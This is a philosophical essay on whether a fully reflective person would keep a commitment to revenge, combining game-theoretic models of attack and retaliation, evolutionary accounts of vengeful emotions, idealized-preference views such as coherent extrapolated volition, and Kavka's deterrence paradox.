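# Revenge as a deterrent commitment: would a fully reflective person keep it?

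## What revenge is and what it means to idealize a person

Revenge means harming someone because they harmed you or your own, at some loss or risk to yourself. Western thinkers since the Stoics have often called it immoral, irrational or both (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak 2013, *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*). Yet it is useful for deterrence, which means preventing an act by making others expect to suffer if they commit it. Once an attack has happened, deterrence has failed, and hitting back seems only to add a second loss to the first. Would someone who knew all the facts and had thought everything through still hit back?

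Suppose a ruler has imprisoned all his rivals, their followers have scattered, and nobody is left who could threaten him. He has punished the rivals for years because they tried to overthrow him, and he now asks a perfectly informed adviser whether to go on. The adviser replies that the punishments use up money and guards and no longer make him any safer. If he wanted only safety, he should stop. But if he wants his enemies to suffer for what they did, the adviser has given him no reason to stop. A 2026 dispute is about a similar ruler. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, asked what such a man would want if he were free of the pressure to stay in power and could learn any fact he liked.

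### Revenge and its neighbours

Philosophers do not agree on what counts as revenge. Jon Elster's 1990 definition, quoted by McCullough and his co-authors, emphasizes that the avenger accepts some sacrifice or risk in order to make people suffer because they made him suffer. Govier (2011), in *Forgiveness and Revenge*, emphasizes the satisfaction the avenger hopes to get by harming the offender or people associated with the offender. She adds that the avenger has to cause the harm. If Michael wrongs his co-worker Ann and then breaks his leg skiing, Ann may gloat, but she has not had her revenge.

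Robert Nozick made pleasure in another's suffering part of the definition of revenge. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, objects with the case of a parent who kills her child's murderer but takes no pleasure in it and is indifferent to what the murderer feels. The objection seems right, so the definition at the head of this section leaves pleasure out. Two narrower terms are also useful: retaliation is the act of hitting back, whatever the motive, and a vindictive person has a strong and lasting desire to see enemies suffer for what they did. A general who shells the other side only because standing policy requires it retaliates without being vindictive.

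Self-defence, as Govier says, is an attempt to ward off a harm, whereas an avenger acts after suffering one. Legal punishment also differs from revenge, because a judge who sentences a burglar represents an institution and has usually lost nothing to the burglar. McCullough and colleagues therefore leave judges out of their account of revenge. But Rosebury describes the border between revenge and punishment as "an irregular hedge in poor repair", and punishment by an injured ruler is both, because the ruler is also the state.

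Revenge is easiest to confuse with retributivism, the view that culpable wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong, and that giving it to them is right or good in itself. Nozick distinguished the two partly because revenge is personal and retribution is not. Suppose the ruler was a tyrant and his rivals rose against him justly. A retributivist would then have no reason to punish them, but a man bent on revenge would have the same reason as before.

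Retributivists offer a good test of what a person wants from punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a convicted rapist who cannot offend again because of an illness. The judge could secretly let him live in comfort on a tropical island, as long as he regularly went to a prison there to be filmed in prison clothes. The public would believe he was suffering and would-be offenders would be deterred, but many people still find the sentence unjust.

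The ruler could do the same with his rivals by filming them in cells but housing them in comfort. If he values their punishment instrumentally, for what it brings about, the film is enough. If he rejects this option because he wants them to actually suffer, he values their suffering intrinsically, for its own sake. Hobbes, whom Rosebury quotes, thought revenge with no future benefit was "tending to no end", because an end always lies in the future. Suzanne Uniacke, by contrast, counts an act as revenge only if it is done for non-instrumental reasons. McCullough and his co-authors think the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred attackers, but a person with that desire can still want revenge for its own sake.

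### A game of attack and retaliation

A numerical example makes the problem with deterrence precise. An attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim, if attacked, decides whether to retaliate. If there is an attack, the attacker gains 4 and the victim loses 6 (call this harm *h*). If the victim retaliates, the victim loses a further 2 (call this loss *c*) and the attacker loses 10.

| What happens | Attacker | Victim |
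|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +4 | −6 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −6 | −8 |

The 2 is net of anything the victim might gain later by retaliating, such as a fiercer reputation. If those gains outweigh the losses, retaliating is in the victim's interest, and there is no puzzle about why the victim would do it.

An attacker who expects retaliation with probability *q* has an expected payoff of 4 − 10*q* from attacking. This is zero at *q* = 0.4, so he doesn't attack if *q* is higher. The victim loses nothing if the attacker believes the threat and at least 6 if he doesn't.

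Game theorists use backward induction to work out whether the attacker should believe the threat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes this method as looking forward and reasoning back: one solves the last move first and works towards the beginning. The victim moves last, and by then she has lost the 6 whatever she does. If she retaliates, she ends up 8 down, and if she holds back, 6 down. A purely forward-looking victim, who cares only about what her act will bring about, therefore holds back. The attacker can work this out too. He expects 4 if he attacks and 0 if he doesn't, so he attacks, even if she swore beforehand to retaliate, because her oath doesn't change the payoffs.

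The argument depends on a strong assumption, stated in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction*, that at every point each player is certain everyone will act rationally from then on. An attacker who thinks the chance that the victim will lose her temper is above 0.4 has reason not to attack.

The threat does work under a second way of solving the game, Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be a best reply to the other's. If she plans to retaliate, his best reply is to stay away, because he would lose 6 by attacking. She loses nothing by planning to retaliate, because he never attacks and she never has to do it. Slantchev finds the same weakness in a crisis between two states. The second state threatens to escalate whatever the first one does, but if the first escalates, the second gets −5 by carrying out the threat and −1 by backing down, so the first should not believe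 the threat. Reinhard Selten's remedy, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires every plan to be the best one from each point of the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. In the game of attack and retaliation, the only outcome that meets this requirement is that he attacks and she does nothing.

Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* gives a reason to doubt that repetition makes the threat credible. A chain store faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another, and fighting the early ones should deter the rest. But the store has no reason to fight the last competitor, since no others will follow. Fighting the second-to-last therefore deters no one either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Selten thought people would plausibly behave differently, and that limited rationality had to be part of the explanation. The ruler's case is simpler because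 he has no future competitors to deter.

### Giving up one's own freedom

The victim's threat fails because she remains free to hold back. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, saw that she might therefore do better with less freedom. His first example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just declares that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the $20,000 he would be willing to pay, and he only has to show the seller that this is true.

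Threats work the same way. Schelling was discussing threats that nobody would want to carry out, before or after the event, when he remarked that "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Suppose the victim deposits a bond of 3, which she forfeits if she fails to retaliate. After an attack, she would now lose 9 in total by holding back and 8 by retaliating, so she would retaliate. The attacker knows this and stays away, so she gets her bond back and never has to retaliate. Schelling lists other means to the same end: staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or delegating retaliation to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further loss.

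Such a commitment works only if the other side sees and understands it. The third party may also agree to release the victim, which puts her back where she started. And if the attacker strikes anyway, through ignorance or miscalculation, she is bound to the course that is worse for her. Even so, the idea changed the field. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the later work of Selten and John Harsanyi on games without binding agreements back to Schelling's questions about commitment.

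Schelling also mentioned briefly that a threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to himself, and that this is probably easiest for people who really do want it that much. If the victim in the game gets satisfaction worth 3 from hitting back, retaliation now leaves her at −5 and restraint at −6, so she retaliates, and by backward induction her threat is credible. The economist Robert Frank later built a theory on this idea, in which passions such as rage serve as internal commitment devices.

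Reed and DeScioli (2017) tested part of it in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole pot. The second player, an actress following a script, first sent a demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70 per cent, which proposers had reason to doubt, they offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded an even split, her expression made no difference. Looking angry therefore made a doubtful threat easier to believe. Because the actress was following a script, the experiment does not show whether angry people carry out their threats.

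From here on, "commitment" means anything that fixes a person's later conduct in advance, whether a device, a plan, a policy or an emotion. Some commitments withstand second thoughts better than others. A general who has burned the bridge behind him cannot retreat, however much he regrets it. But a plan or a grudge is part of the person who has it, so it may not survive further thought.

### Two ways of idealizing a person

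To idealize a person is to work out what that person would want with full information, clear thinking and enough time. A more modest version is to ask a fully informed adviser. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help will consider what Fred would choose if he knew it too, and give him box B.

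The adviser adds facts and the inferences that follow from them, but doesn't change Fred's aim, which was always to get the diamond. The same kind of advice would lead the ruler to end any punishment based on a mistake, such as when a prisoner he hates for treason never betrayed him or the plot he fears doesn't exist. It may not change the mind of a ruler who has his facts right and wants his enemies to suffer.

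A more ambitious form comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004), he proposed that the goal of a very powerful AI should be what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments, understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a greater ability to change themselves.

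So CEV can change a person's aims as well as correct his errors. A ruler who is privately ashamed of his hatred could rid himself of it, while one who is proud of it might use the same powers to protect it from doubt. In either case, the process starts from the ruler's own wishes, including his wishes about what sort of man to be, and adds no outside moral standard.

Yudkowsky meant CEV for humanity as a whole. He wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and the prisoners' wish to be left in peace interferes with the ruler's wish to hurt them. If the AI extrapolated only the ruler's wishes, that conflict would no longer stand in the way of revenge. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* makes the general point with a "CEO-CEV", which extrapolates only the wishes of the head of the company that builds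 the AI. Everyone else's interests would then count only as far as that person, on reflection, cared about them.

It is also unclear how much authority the result would have. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the term "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value. Carlsmith is drawn to the view but doubts that it yields a privileged standard, partly because the idealizing procedure may be indeterminate. For example, the ruler might end up wanting something different if he read his prisoners' letters before the names of his own dead than if he read them afterwards, and it is hard to say which order is ideal.

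### Where the views divide

Suppose the victim in the game has been through all this, and the attacker has attacked despite her threat. She loses 6 if she does nothing and 8 if she retaliates. Some philosophers think that on reflection she would reject retaliation. The threat was worth making, but it no longer has a purpose, and she would be losing 2 more for nothing. Others think she would still retaliate, as part of a good plan. If "retaliate when attacked" was the best plan she had, they argue, she has reason to stick to it even when it turns out badly. The two sides disagree directly over Gregory Kavka's deterrence dilemma, in which it is best to intend to retaliate but worse to do it.

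On a bolder view, reflection would lead her to value retaliation for its own sake. The table would then be incomplete, because it includes what she loses by retaliating but omits the value she now sees in it.

What real vindictive people would become is a separate and largely psychological question. The ruler might keep wanting his rivals to suffer, even though no argument supported it, because nothing he learned happened to weaken the wish. Or he might lose the wish over a long and safe life, even if the philosophers who defend retaliation are right.

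## Why evolution could favour a desire for revenge

The ruler's wish to see his rivals suffer may come from an evolved desire for revenge. If natural selection favoured this desire, it did so because people who took revenge tended to leave more descendants than people who let attacks pass. The psychologist Michael McCullough and his co-authors think attackers and onlookers learn from retaliation to treat the victim better, so that over time the victim gains more than he or she loses by retaliating. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer offered a different explanation, in which a given act of retaliation may never make up for the losses it brings, and the benefit comes from being someone whom others expect to retaliate.

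### What an attack reveals

McCullough and colleagues start from the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much weight a person gives to another's welfare relative to their own when making decisions. In *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice*, Petersen, Sell and colleagues describe it as a number that the mind stores for each familiar person and updates with new information.

The ratio can be treated as the weight, *w*, that a person gives to another's losses relative to his own. He acts at the other's expense when his own gain is larger than *w* times the other's loss. If *w* is 1, he counts the other's loss as heavily as his own. If it is 0, he ignores that loss, and if it is negative, he will accept a loss himself to make the other worse off.

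In the game of attack and retaliation, the attacker gains 4 and the victim loses 6. An attacker with *w* = 0.8 would count the victim's loss as 4.8 and leave her alone, while one with *w* = 0.5 would count it as 3 and attack. If he attacks, she can therefore infer that his *w* is below 4/6, or about 0.67. If he had done the same damage for a gain of only 1, she could infer that it was below about 0.17. Petersen and colleagues therefore predicted that, for the same harm, people would be angrier when the wrongdoer gained less, and they report studies that support this. They also cite research in which people judged theft less harshly if the thief was trying to feed a family in need.

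A victim learns nothing about *w* from an accident, because the person who caused it was not trading her welfare against his own. According to McCullough and colleagues, whether deliberate harm angers her depends on whether it is worse treatment than she expected from that person. Parents put up with their children's tantrums and begging because they never expected equal regard from them.

### What retaliation changes

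McCullough and colleagues propose that the desire for revenge evolved because retaliation made other people raise their *w* towards the avenger. The attacker in the game ends up with −6 instead of +4, but this gives him a reason to behave differently next time only if he expects the victim to retaliate again. He has to connect the loss with his own act, remember who inflicted it and work out which other acts would provoke her. Onlookers can also learn to expect retaliation, without getting hurt themselves, but the lesson is harder to learn if she retaliates only occasionally.

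Retaliation does not make the attacker care about his victim. McCullough and colleagues, following Petersen and colleagues, distinguish two weights that a person can give to another's welfare. The monitored weight governs what he does when the other person or her allies might find out and respond, and the intrinsic weight governs what he does when they can't. For example, a worker may treat a feared colleague carefully in the office but criticise him in private, whereas a parent looks after a child whether or not the child will ever know.

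Revenge deters by raising the monitored weight. Suppose the attacker's intrinsic *w* stays at 0.5, but fear of the victim raises his monitored *w* to 0.8. If she would find out, he will now pass up a gain of 4 that would cause her a loss of 6, but he will still take it if she wouldn't. Petersen and colleagues list physical strength, coalition size, status and access to resources among the things that raise monitored weight. They add that people under a powerful and oppressive elite have reason to show it great regard while feeling very little, because they would be better off without it.

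The ruler's rivals are in that position. Punishing them can make them careful, but he can't expect it to make them loyal, and while they are locked up they have little left to be careful about. Any remaining benefit of this kind has to come from people outside the prison.

### Forgiveness and the limits on evolved revenge

Other people have a desire for revenge too, so an avenger may provoke a counter-attack. If two players each copy the other's last move, a single hostile act can start a long cycle of retaliation. Revenge can also turn a friend into an enemy, and the avenger loses the benefits the friendship would have brought. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second evolved system, for forgiveness, which inhibits revenge when the harm to the avenger would outweigh the benefit of deterrence.

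This system depends on two estimates: how likely the offender is to harm the victim again, and how much the relationship is still worth to her. When the risk is low and the relationship valuable, she holds back and shows she is willing to resume normal dealings if he behaves better. She then tries to raise his intrinsic weight, for example by reminding him of what she has done for him. A weak man who holds back because he would lose to a strong one is not forgiving him in this sense.

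Some evidence fits the proposal. In an earlier study by McCullough's group, people who still saw value in a relationship forgave faster over the 100 days after the offence, even after the researchers allowed for closeness, the painfulness of the offence and any apology. Participants reported this value themselves, on items such as thinking about what they still liked in the relationship, so their answers may partly have reflected forgiveness already under way. Findings on apology are stronger evidence. Apologies work better when they come with remorse or an effort to repair the damage, and a bare admission of guilt can make forgiveness less likely. The theory predicts this, because a bare admission confirms that the harm was deliberate and gives no sign that it won't happen again.

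On this account, evolved revenge is already conditional. McCullough and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a valued partner commits an offence that nobody else knows about, then shows convincingly that he never will or never could repeat it. Revenge in that case would deter nothing. They also say that revenge is unnecessary once the offender has lost the power to do harm, apart from its effect on third parties, and they mention reconciliation rituals in which people surrender their weapons.

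The ruler's rivals can no longer harm him, which should weaken his desire to punish them. But they are worth nothing to him as partners, so he lacks the usual motive for forgiving them. McCullough and colleagues also say that a low risk of further harm should inhibit revenge only "to some extent". They expect people to sometimes take revenge on strangers they will never meet again, such as rude drivers.

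### Anger as a commitment

If retaliation always led to better treatment later that outweighed the immediate loss, a patient person could retaliate by calculation alone. Retaliation is harder to explain in the game, where it leaves the victim worse off overall and a calculating victim would hold back.

Frank and Hirshleifer thought emotions solve this problem. As Reed and DeScioli explain the theory, anger makes a person carry out a threat even when doing so also harms her, and an angry face lets the other side see this before they act. Deterrence needs both parts, because showing anger is only a bluff if she never retaliates, and retaliating out of anger that nobody foresaw harms her without deterring anyone.

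The game shows how visible the anger has to be. Let *p*, the recognition probability, be the chance that a would-be attacker foresees that an avenger would retaliate. Let *u* be the share of would-be attackers whom no threat deters, perhaps because they are drunk or desperate. The others leave an avenger alone if they recognise her as one, and otherwise take her for harmless and attack. The payoffs now stand for reproductive success, and each encounter involves one would-be attacker.

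A harmless person loses *h* in every encounter. An avenger escapes only when the attacker is open to deterrence and also recognises her, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *u*). In all other encounters she loses *h* + *c*. Vengefulness therefore pays when

(*h* + *c*)[1 − *p*(1 − *u*)] < *h*, that is, when *p*(1 − *u*) > *c*/(*h* + *c*).

With *h* = 6 and *c* = 2, the right-hand side is 2/8, or 0.25. Suppose a fifth of attackers cannot be deterred, so that *u* = 0.2. If attackers recognise an avenger half the time, *p*(1 − *u*) is 0.4, which is above 0.25. She is attacked in 60 per cent of encounters and loses 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, against 6 for a harmless person, so she does better than a harmless person would. If attackers recognise her only a fifth of the time, *p*(1 − *u*) is 0.16, which is below 0.25. She is attacked in 84 per cent of encounters and loses 6.72 on average, so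 she would do better to be harmless.

Each act of retaliation leaves the avenger worse off by 2 and brings her no benefit. A vengeful temper can still be worth having because it deters attacks.

The condition is easier to meet when victims lose a lot from an attack and little from retaliating. If they lost as much from retaliating as from the attack itself, *p*(1 − *u*) would have to exceed 0.5. If three quarters or more of attackers could not be deterred, vengefulness would not be an advantage in the original game, even if everyone recognised it.

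### Visible, partly visible and hidden tempers

The results for different values of *p*, with *u* still at 0.2, are as follows.

| Recognition probability | Chance of an attack on an avenger | Avenger's average payoff | Harmless person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hidden) | 1 | −8 | −6 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | −6.72 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −4.8 | −6 |
| 1 (fully visible) | 0.2 | −1.6 | −6 |

When tempers are hidden, an avenger is treated like everyone else but loses more by retaliating, so selection works against her. When they are fully visible, she does far better than a harmless person. When they are partly visible, she does better only if *p* is above 0.3125.

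These figures assume that avengers are rare, so an attacker can safely treat anyone he doesn't recognise as harmless. As avengers become more common, this becomes dangerous. The attacker in the game stays away if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 0.4. With *p* = 0.5, the chance of retaliation from someone he doesn't recognise reaches 0.4 when about 57 per cent of the population are avengers. Beyond that point he avoids everyone, and harmless people do better than avengers because they get the same protection without the losses from retaliating. The share of avengers then falls again. The population can settle at 57 per cent avengers, with attackers who can be deterred attacking about a quarter of the people they don't recognise. Avengers and harmless people then each lose 2.4 per encounter, compared with the 6 that everyone would lose if nobody were vengeful.

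In *Equilibrium vengeance*, the economists Friedman and Singh (2009) found a similar pattern in a more elaborate model. People in a large population meet at random and play a social dilemma, a game in which both players can gain by cooperating but one can exploit the other. They sometimes act by mistake and sometimes misread whether the other person is vengeful. Many outcomes are possible in the short run, but only two pass the paper's test for long-run evolution. In one, only people without a taste for vengeance remain, and nobody gains from cooperation. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful people both survive, and both gain.

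Evolution could therefore favour some vengefulness without making everyone vengeful, but it might also eliminate the trait. Vengefulness may be more likely to survive in small communities. Friedman and Singh's *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (2003) examined how social norms within a group could help costly vengeance persist. People who live together also have more opportunity to learn who retaliates, which raises *p*.

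An avenger can publicise her revenge to deter others. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) models punishers who give up some of their payoff to publicise a punishment after carrying it out. Two people meet once, and each either cooperates or defects. In one example, a defector gets 2 from a cooperator but loses 3 if she punishes him, which leaves him with −1. A fearful defector, who has heard of her and so cooperates with her, gets 1. The punisher also gets 1 from him, but she loses 3 in all to a defector who ignores the warning, including what she gives up to punish him and publicise it. Punishers who advertise and defectors who take notice therefore help each other spread. This makes it easier for punishment to survive even though it lowers the punisher's own payoff. The model doesn't include anyone who advertises a punishment that never happened.

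### Mimics

Liars of that kind are a serious problem for Frank's theory. Suppose a mimic scowls exactly like an avenger but never retaliates. With *p* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.2, he is attacked as often as she is but loses only 6 each time. He loses 3.6 per encounter on average, while she loses 4.8. Mimics therefore become more common and avengers rarer, which makes a scowl a less reliable sign of retaliation. Once fewer than 40 per cent of scowling people would retaliate, attackers have no reason to heed a scowl. Avengers then lose 8 in every encounter and everyone else loses 6.

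Real anger can survive if it is hard enough to fake. The mimic's advantage over the avenger is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per encounter, so he loses it if producing a convincing imitation reduces his payoff by more than that. Frank emphasized bodily signs that people can't easily produce at will, and McCullough and colleagues cite him when they suggest that a blush makes an apology more believable because it is hard to fake. An angry face seems easier to fake. In Reed and DeScioli's bargaining experiment, a trained actress faked the scowl that raised the offers. But she was bargaining with strangers over a single dollar, and they couldn't check her past behaviour.

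Expressions can carry some information even if people can fake them. In another of their experiments, Reed and DeScioli filmed people talking before a game in which each could cooperate or defect. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, even when their smiles lacked the muscle movement associated with real pleasure. But people who saw more smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate. They may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to exploit a cooperative partner. Since smiles go with promises, the experiment is only indirect evidence about anger.

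Fessler and Quintelier argue in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* that signals based on objective commitments are more trustworthy than those based on subjective ones, which gives a further reason for doubt. A person has a subjective commitment when she simply values one course of action above the others, and an objective commitment when she has done something that would leave her worse off if she changed course. A suicide bomber who acts out of outrage may falter at the last moment. One who has recorded a video announcing his attack is more reliable, because he and his family would be outcasts if he backed out. If Fessler and Quintelier are right, a bond like the one in Schelling's solution should deter better than a temper, as long as a bond is available.

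They also object to calling emotions commitment devices, because this divides a person into a strategist and an emotional self that the strategist works on. The objection is fair if someone deliberately works herself into a rage before a negotiation. It has less force against the evolutionary theory, which needs no inner strategist because nobody chose the temper.

A history of retaliation is harder to fake than a vengeful face, because the only sure way to acquire that history is to retaliate. This gives avengers some protection from mimics, at least among people who know each other. We can't tell from the game how well a known readiness for revenge protects people in practice, which is an empirical question.

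### Doubts about a revenge system

Several commentators on McCullough and colleagues accepted that revenge can deter but doubted that people have a system designed for it. Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais thought that anger, together with general abilities such as foresight and taking another's perspective, would be enough to produce revenge. Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett suggested that a single system for reciprocity leads people to repay both favours and injuries. They asked for evidence that a person can lose one tendency without the other, such as a patient with brain damage who still returns kindness but no longer returns harm.

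McCullough and colleagues replied that general abilities don't explain why people respond to injury with anger rather than joy. Someone who can foresee the effects of every response still needs a motive for choosing one of them. They added that even if the parts evolved for other purposes, something has to explain why they came to work together in a way that produces retaliation. This is a good answer to the suggestion that deterrence is a lucky side effect. It doesn't show that the system is separate from reciprocity in general, and they offered no case of the kind Dellis and Spurrett had requested. The number of systems that produce the desire makes little difference to whether a reflective person would keep it.

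Dellis and Spurrett also noticed that a ratio doesn't determine how much revenge is enough. Someone who would give up 1 to make an enemy lose 10 should, by the same ratio, give up a million to make him lose ten million. Yet ancient law codes set fixed penalties, such as an eye for an eye. The welfare tradeoff ratio may explain why the victim is angry, but something more is needed to explain when she will be satisfied.

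The economist Herbert Gintis made a more damaging objection. People punish wrongdoers even when they can gain no reputation by it, and McCullough and colleagues attribute this to a mind that evolved in small groups, where people usually met again. Gintis answered that people today can readily tell when they can build a reputation and when they can't. If that ability evolved, encounters that didn't affect reputation must have been common enough to matter. He added that hunter-gatherers often act in secret, for instance by hiding a kill, and that ancestral groups were less closed than the theory requires. In his view, people seek revenge when someone has wronged them or broken a norm, and may do so even when it deters no one.

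McCullough and colleagues replied that an evolved response can outlast the danger that produced it. Their example was the yellow-bellied marmots of Colorado, which have not met wolves since the 1930s but still stop feeding and hide when they see a life-sized picture of one. The example shows that their explanation is possible, but it doesn't answer Gintis's point that people, unlike the marmots, can tell when the original conditions are absent and often act on that knowledge. A mind that adjusts to the chance of future dealings, but never quite treats it as zero, would fit both sides' observations.

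### A simpler and older origin

Wiegman, in *Payback without Bookkeeping*, agrees that the motives behind revenge are evolved instincts but doubts that they began as a way of deterring attackers. On McCullough and colleagues' theory, an avenger has to tell deliberate harm from accidental harm, and only a handful of species besides humans have shown that they can. Revenge would then be no older than the primates. But rats do something that looks much like revenge. A male with a territory, even one that has never fought before, will attack an unfamiliar male. The intruder usually turns defensive, and since a rat that has lost one fight tends to give way in the next, he is already deterred by then. But if he can't get out of the cage, the attacks can go on for almost an hour.

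A caged intruder can't end the fight by leaving, as it normally would, so the hour of attacks may be partly an artefact of the cage. Wiegman himself presents the animal evidence as a reason to look for another explanation rather than as a refutation.

His alternative comes from a model of animal contests, the war of attrition. Two equally strong animals want something worth 10 to each of them. The longer they fight, the more each loses, and whichever animal persists longer wins. Persisting for a fixed time is never a stable strategy, because another strategy can always do better against it. The stable strategy is to choose the time at random, and its average payoff is zero, because the losses from fighting cancel out the gains from winning. If the animals tossed a coin instead, each would get 5 on average.

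Animals can't toss a coin for a prize, but they can let whichever was there first keep it. This convention works as well as a coin toss if each animal is the owner about half the time. But it lasts only if owners fight intruders who ignore it. If owners gave up whenever they stood to lose more from a fight than the prize was worth, intruders who challenged them would spread. Owners therefore need an unlearned readiness to fight at a loss. On average, they lose as much in the fight as the prize is worth, and Wiegman calls this "payback in its most primitive form".

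He concludes that payback first served to uphold the convention, which benefited the whole population, and later came to deter attacks on the individual. In support, he notes that a population could settle on the opposite convention, in which the newcomer takes the prize and the owner yields. Newcomers would then do the fighting, and the same readiness to fight would no longer protect anyone's possessions.

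Wiegman's theory overlaps with the deterrence theory of McCullough and colleagues, because intruders who respect ownership do so where owners would fight. But the two theories differ on what sets off the desire for revenge. McCullough and colleagues say it is evidence that someone gives the victim's welfare too little weight. Wiegman says it can be any frustrated expectation of keeping or getting something, and he cites infants who become angry when an expected reward fails to arrive. His theory also gives less reason to expect the desire to fade once the danger has passed, because it holds that the desire did not begin as a response to future danger.

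### The attack on Frank's game theory

Ross and Dumouchel, in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), accept that Frank found something real but reject his theory of it. They argue that he depends on David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization, in which a rational person sticks to a cooperative disposition even where breaking it would bring a higher payoff. Following the game theorist Ken Binmore, they hold that no consistent mathematics allows for this. The usual reason is that the payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything the players care about. If an angry victim prefers to retaliate, then retaliation has the higher payoff for her, so she is playing a different game, not constraining herself.

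This is a sound criticism of anyone who says that the victim rationally chooses the lower of her own payoffs. But the evolutionary argument doesn't need that claim if it uses one payoff table for what the victim wants and another for her reproductive success. If revenge satisfies her enough, retaliating gives her the higher payoff in the first table, even though it still leaves her at −8 in the second, compared with −6 for holding back. She acts on the first table and selection acts on the second, which is all that the condition *p*(1 − *u*) > *c*/(*h* + *c*) requires.

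Ross and Dumouchel also reject Frank's view of emotions as inner states. They propose that emotions are social signals, and that shared conventions outside the individual determine which signals count as anger. The signals help people settle which game they are playing. On this view, emotions can support commitments in assurance games, where each person wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If Ross and Dumouchel are right, anger does more to coordinate people's expectations, and less to bind the angry person, than Frank supposed.

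### Why the desire evolved and what it aims at

Reed and DeScioli use disgust to show that an emotion's purpose in evolution can differ from what a person has in mind. Disgust protects people from infection, but people felt it long before anyone had heard of microbes, and they still feel it towards a dead cockroach they know is sterile.

Biologists call the reason a trait spread its ultimate cause, and the mechanism that produces the behaviour in an individual its proximate cause. McCullough and colleagues use this distinction against the neuroscientist Rongjun Yu, who suggested that revenge serves mainly to relieve the pain of unfair treatment. They reply that relief may well motivate the avenger, but it doesn't explain why a mind that finds relief in revenge evolved. And even if revenge evolved because it deterred attackers, it doesn't follow that avengers want to deter anyone. Petersen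 and colleagues likewise say that anger evolved to make others show more regard, though the angry person doesn't consciously intend this. Wiegman allows that someone plotting revenge may want only payback.

Frank's theory gives a reason to expect this gap. A victim who wanted only to deter the attack would have no reason to retaliate once it had happened. To make her threat believable, she has to want something she can still get after deterrence has failed, such as the attacker's suffering. The ruler may have such a desire. If so, his adviser can explain how it evolved without showing that punishment fails to give him what he wants. Whether the explanation should weaken his desire is a separate question.

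## The case that a reflective agent would not retaliate once a threat has failed

Unlike a victim who wants her attacker to suffer, one who made her threat only to stay safe gains nothing by retaliating. Several philosophers think she should hold back, even if she was right to make the threat and to mean it.

### Kavka's deterrence dilemma

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat will very likely work, but the nation has to mean it, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the rival attacks anyway, retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating what is left of the world. It would also kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation knows it ought not to retaliate.

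The general case has four conditions. The defender probably has to intend to retaliate in order to prevent a very harmful and unjust act. The intention would very likely prevent it. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the act, or less. And if the act took place, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Since deterrence depends only on what the attacker believes, a good liar could deter an attack without intending to retaliate. Kavka therefore supposes that the defender lies badly, or that the attacker is shrewd and knows her well. He admits that few real cases are like this, because bluffing usually has a fair chance of success.

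MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes the dilemma for a defender whose only relevant preference is that everyone should suffer as little harm as possible. In the game of attack and retaliation, an attack alone does 6 units of harm. Retaliation adds 2 to the victim's losses and 10 to the attacker's, for a total of 18. Suppose the attacker is sure to strike unless the defender intends to retaliate, and that the intention would deter him with probability *d*. The expected harm is 6 without the intention and 18(1 − *d*) with it, so she should form it if *d* is above two thirds. With *d* = 0.9, it reduces the expected harm from 6 to 1.8. If she counts only her own losses, the expected harm with the intention is 8(1 − *d*), and *d* only has to be above 0.25. But once he has struck, *d* no longer matters, and retaliating would add 12 to the total harm, including 2 to her own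 losses.

Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle is very plausible. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because his victim first dies of a heart attack, seems as bad as a murderer. Likewise, a man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult deserves no credit if that insult never comes.

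Kavka answers that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what the attacker does. If it deters the attack, the defender never has to act on it. She may have no desire to retaliate. She wants to have the intention, and she accepts some risk that she will carry it out.

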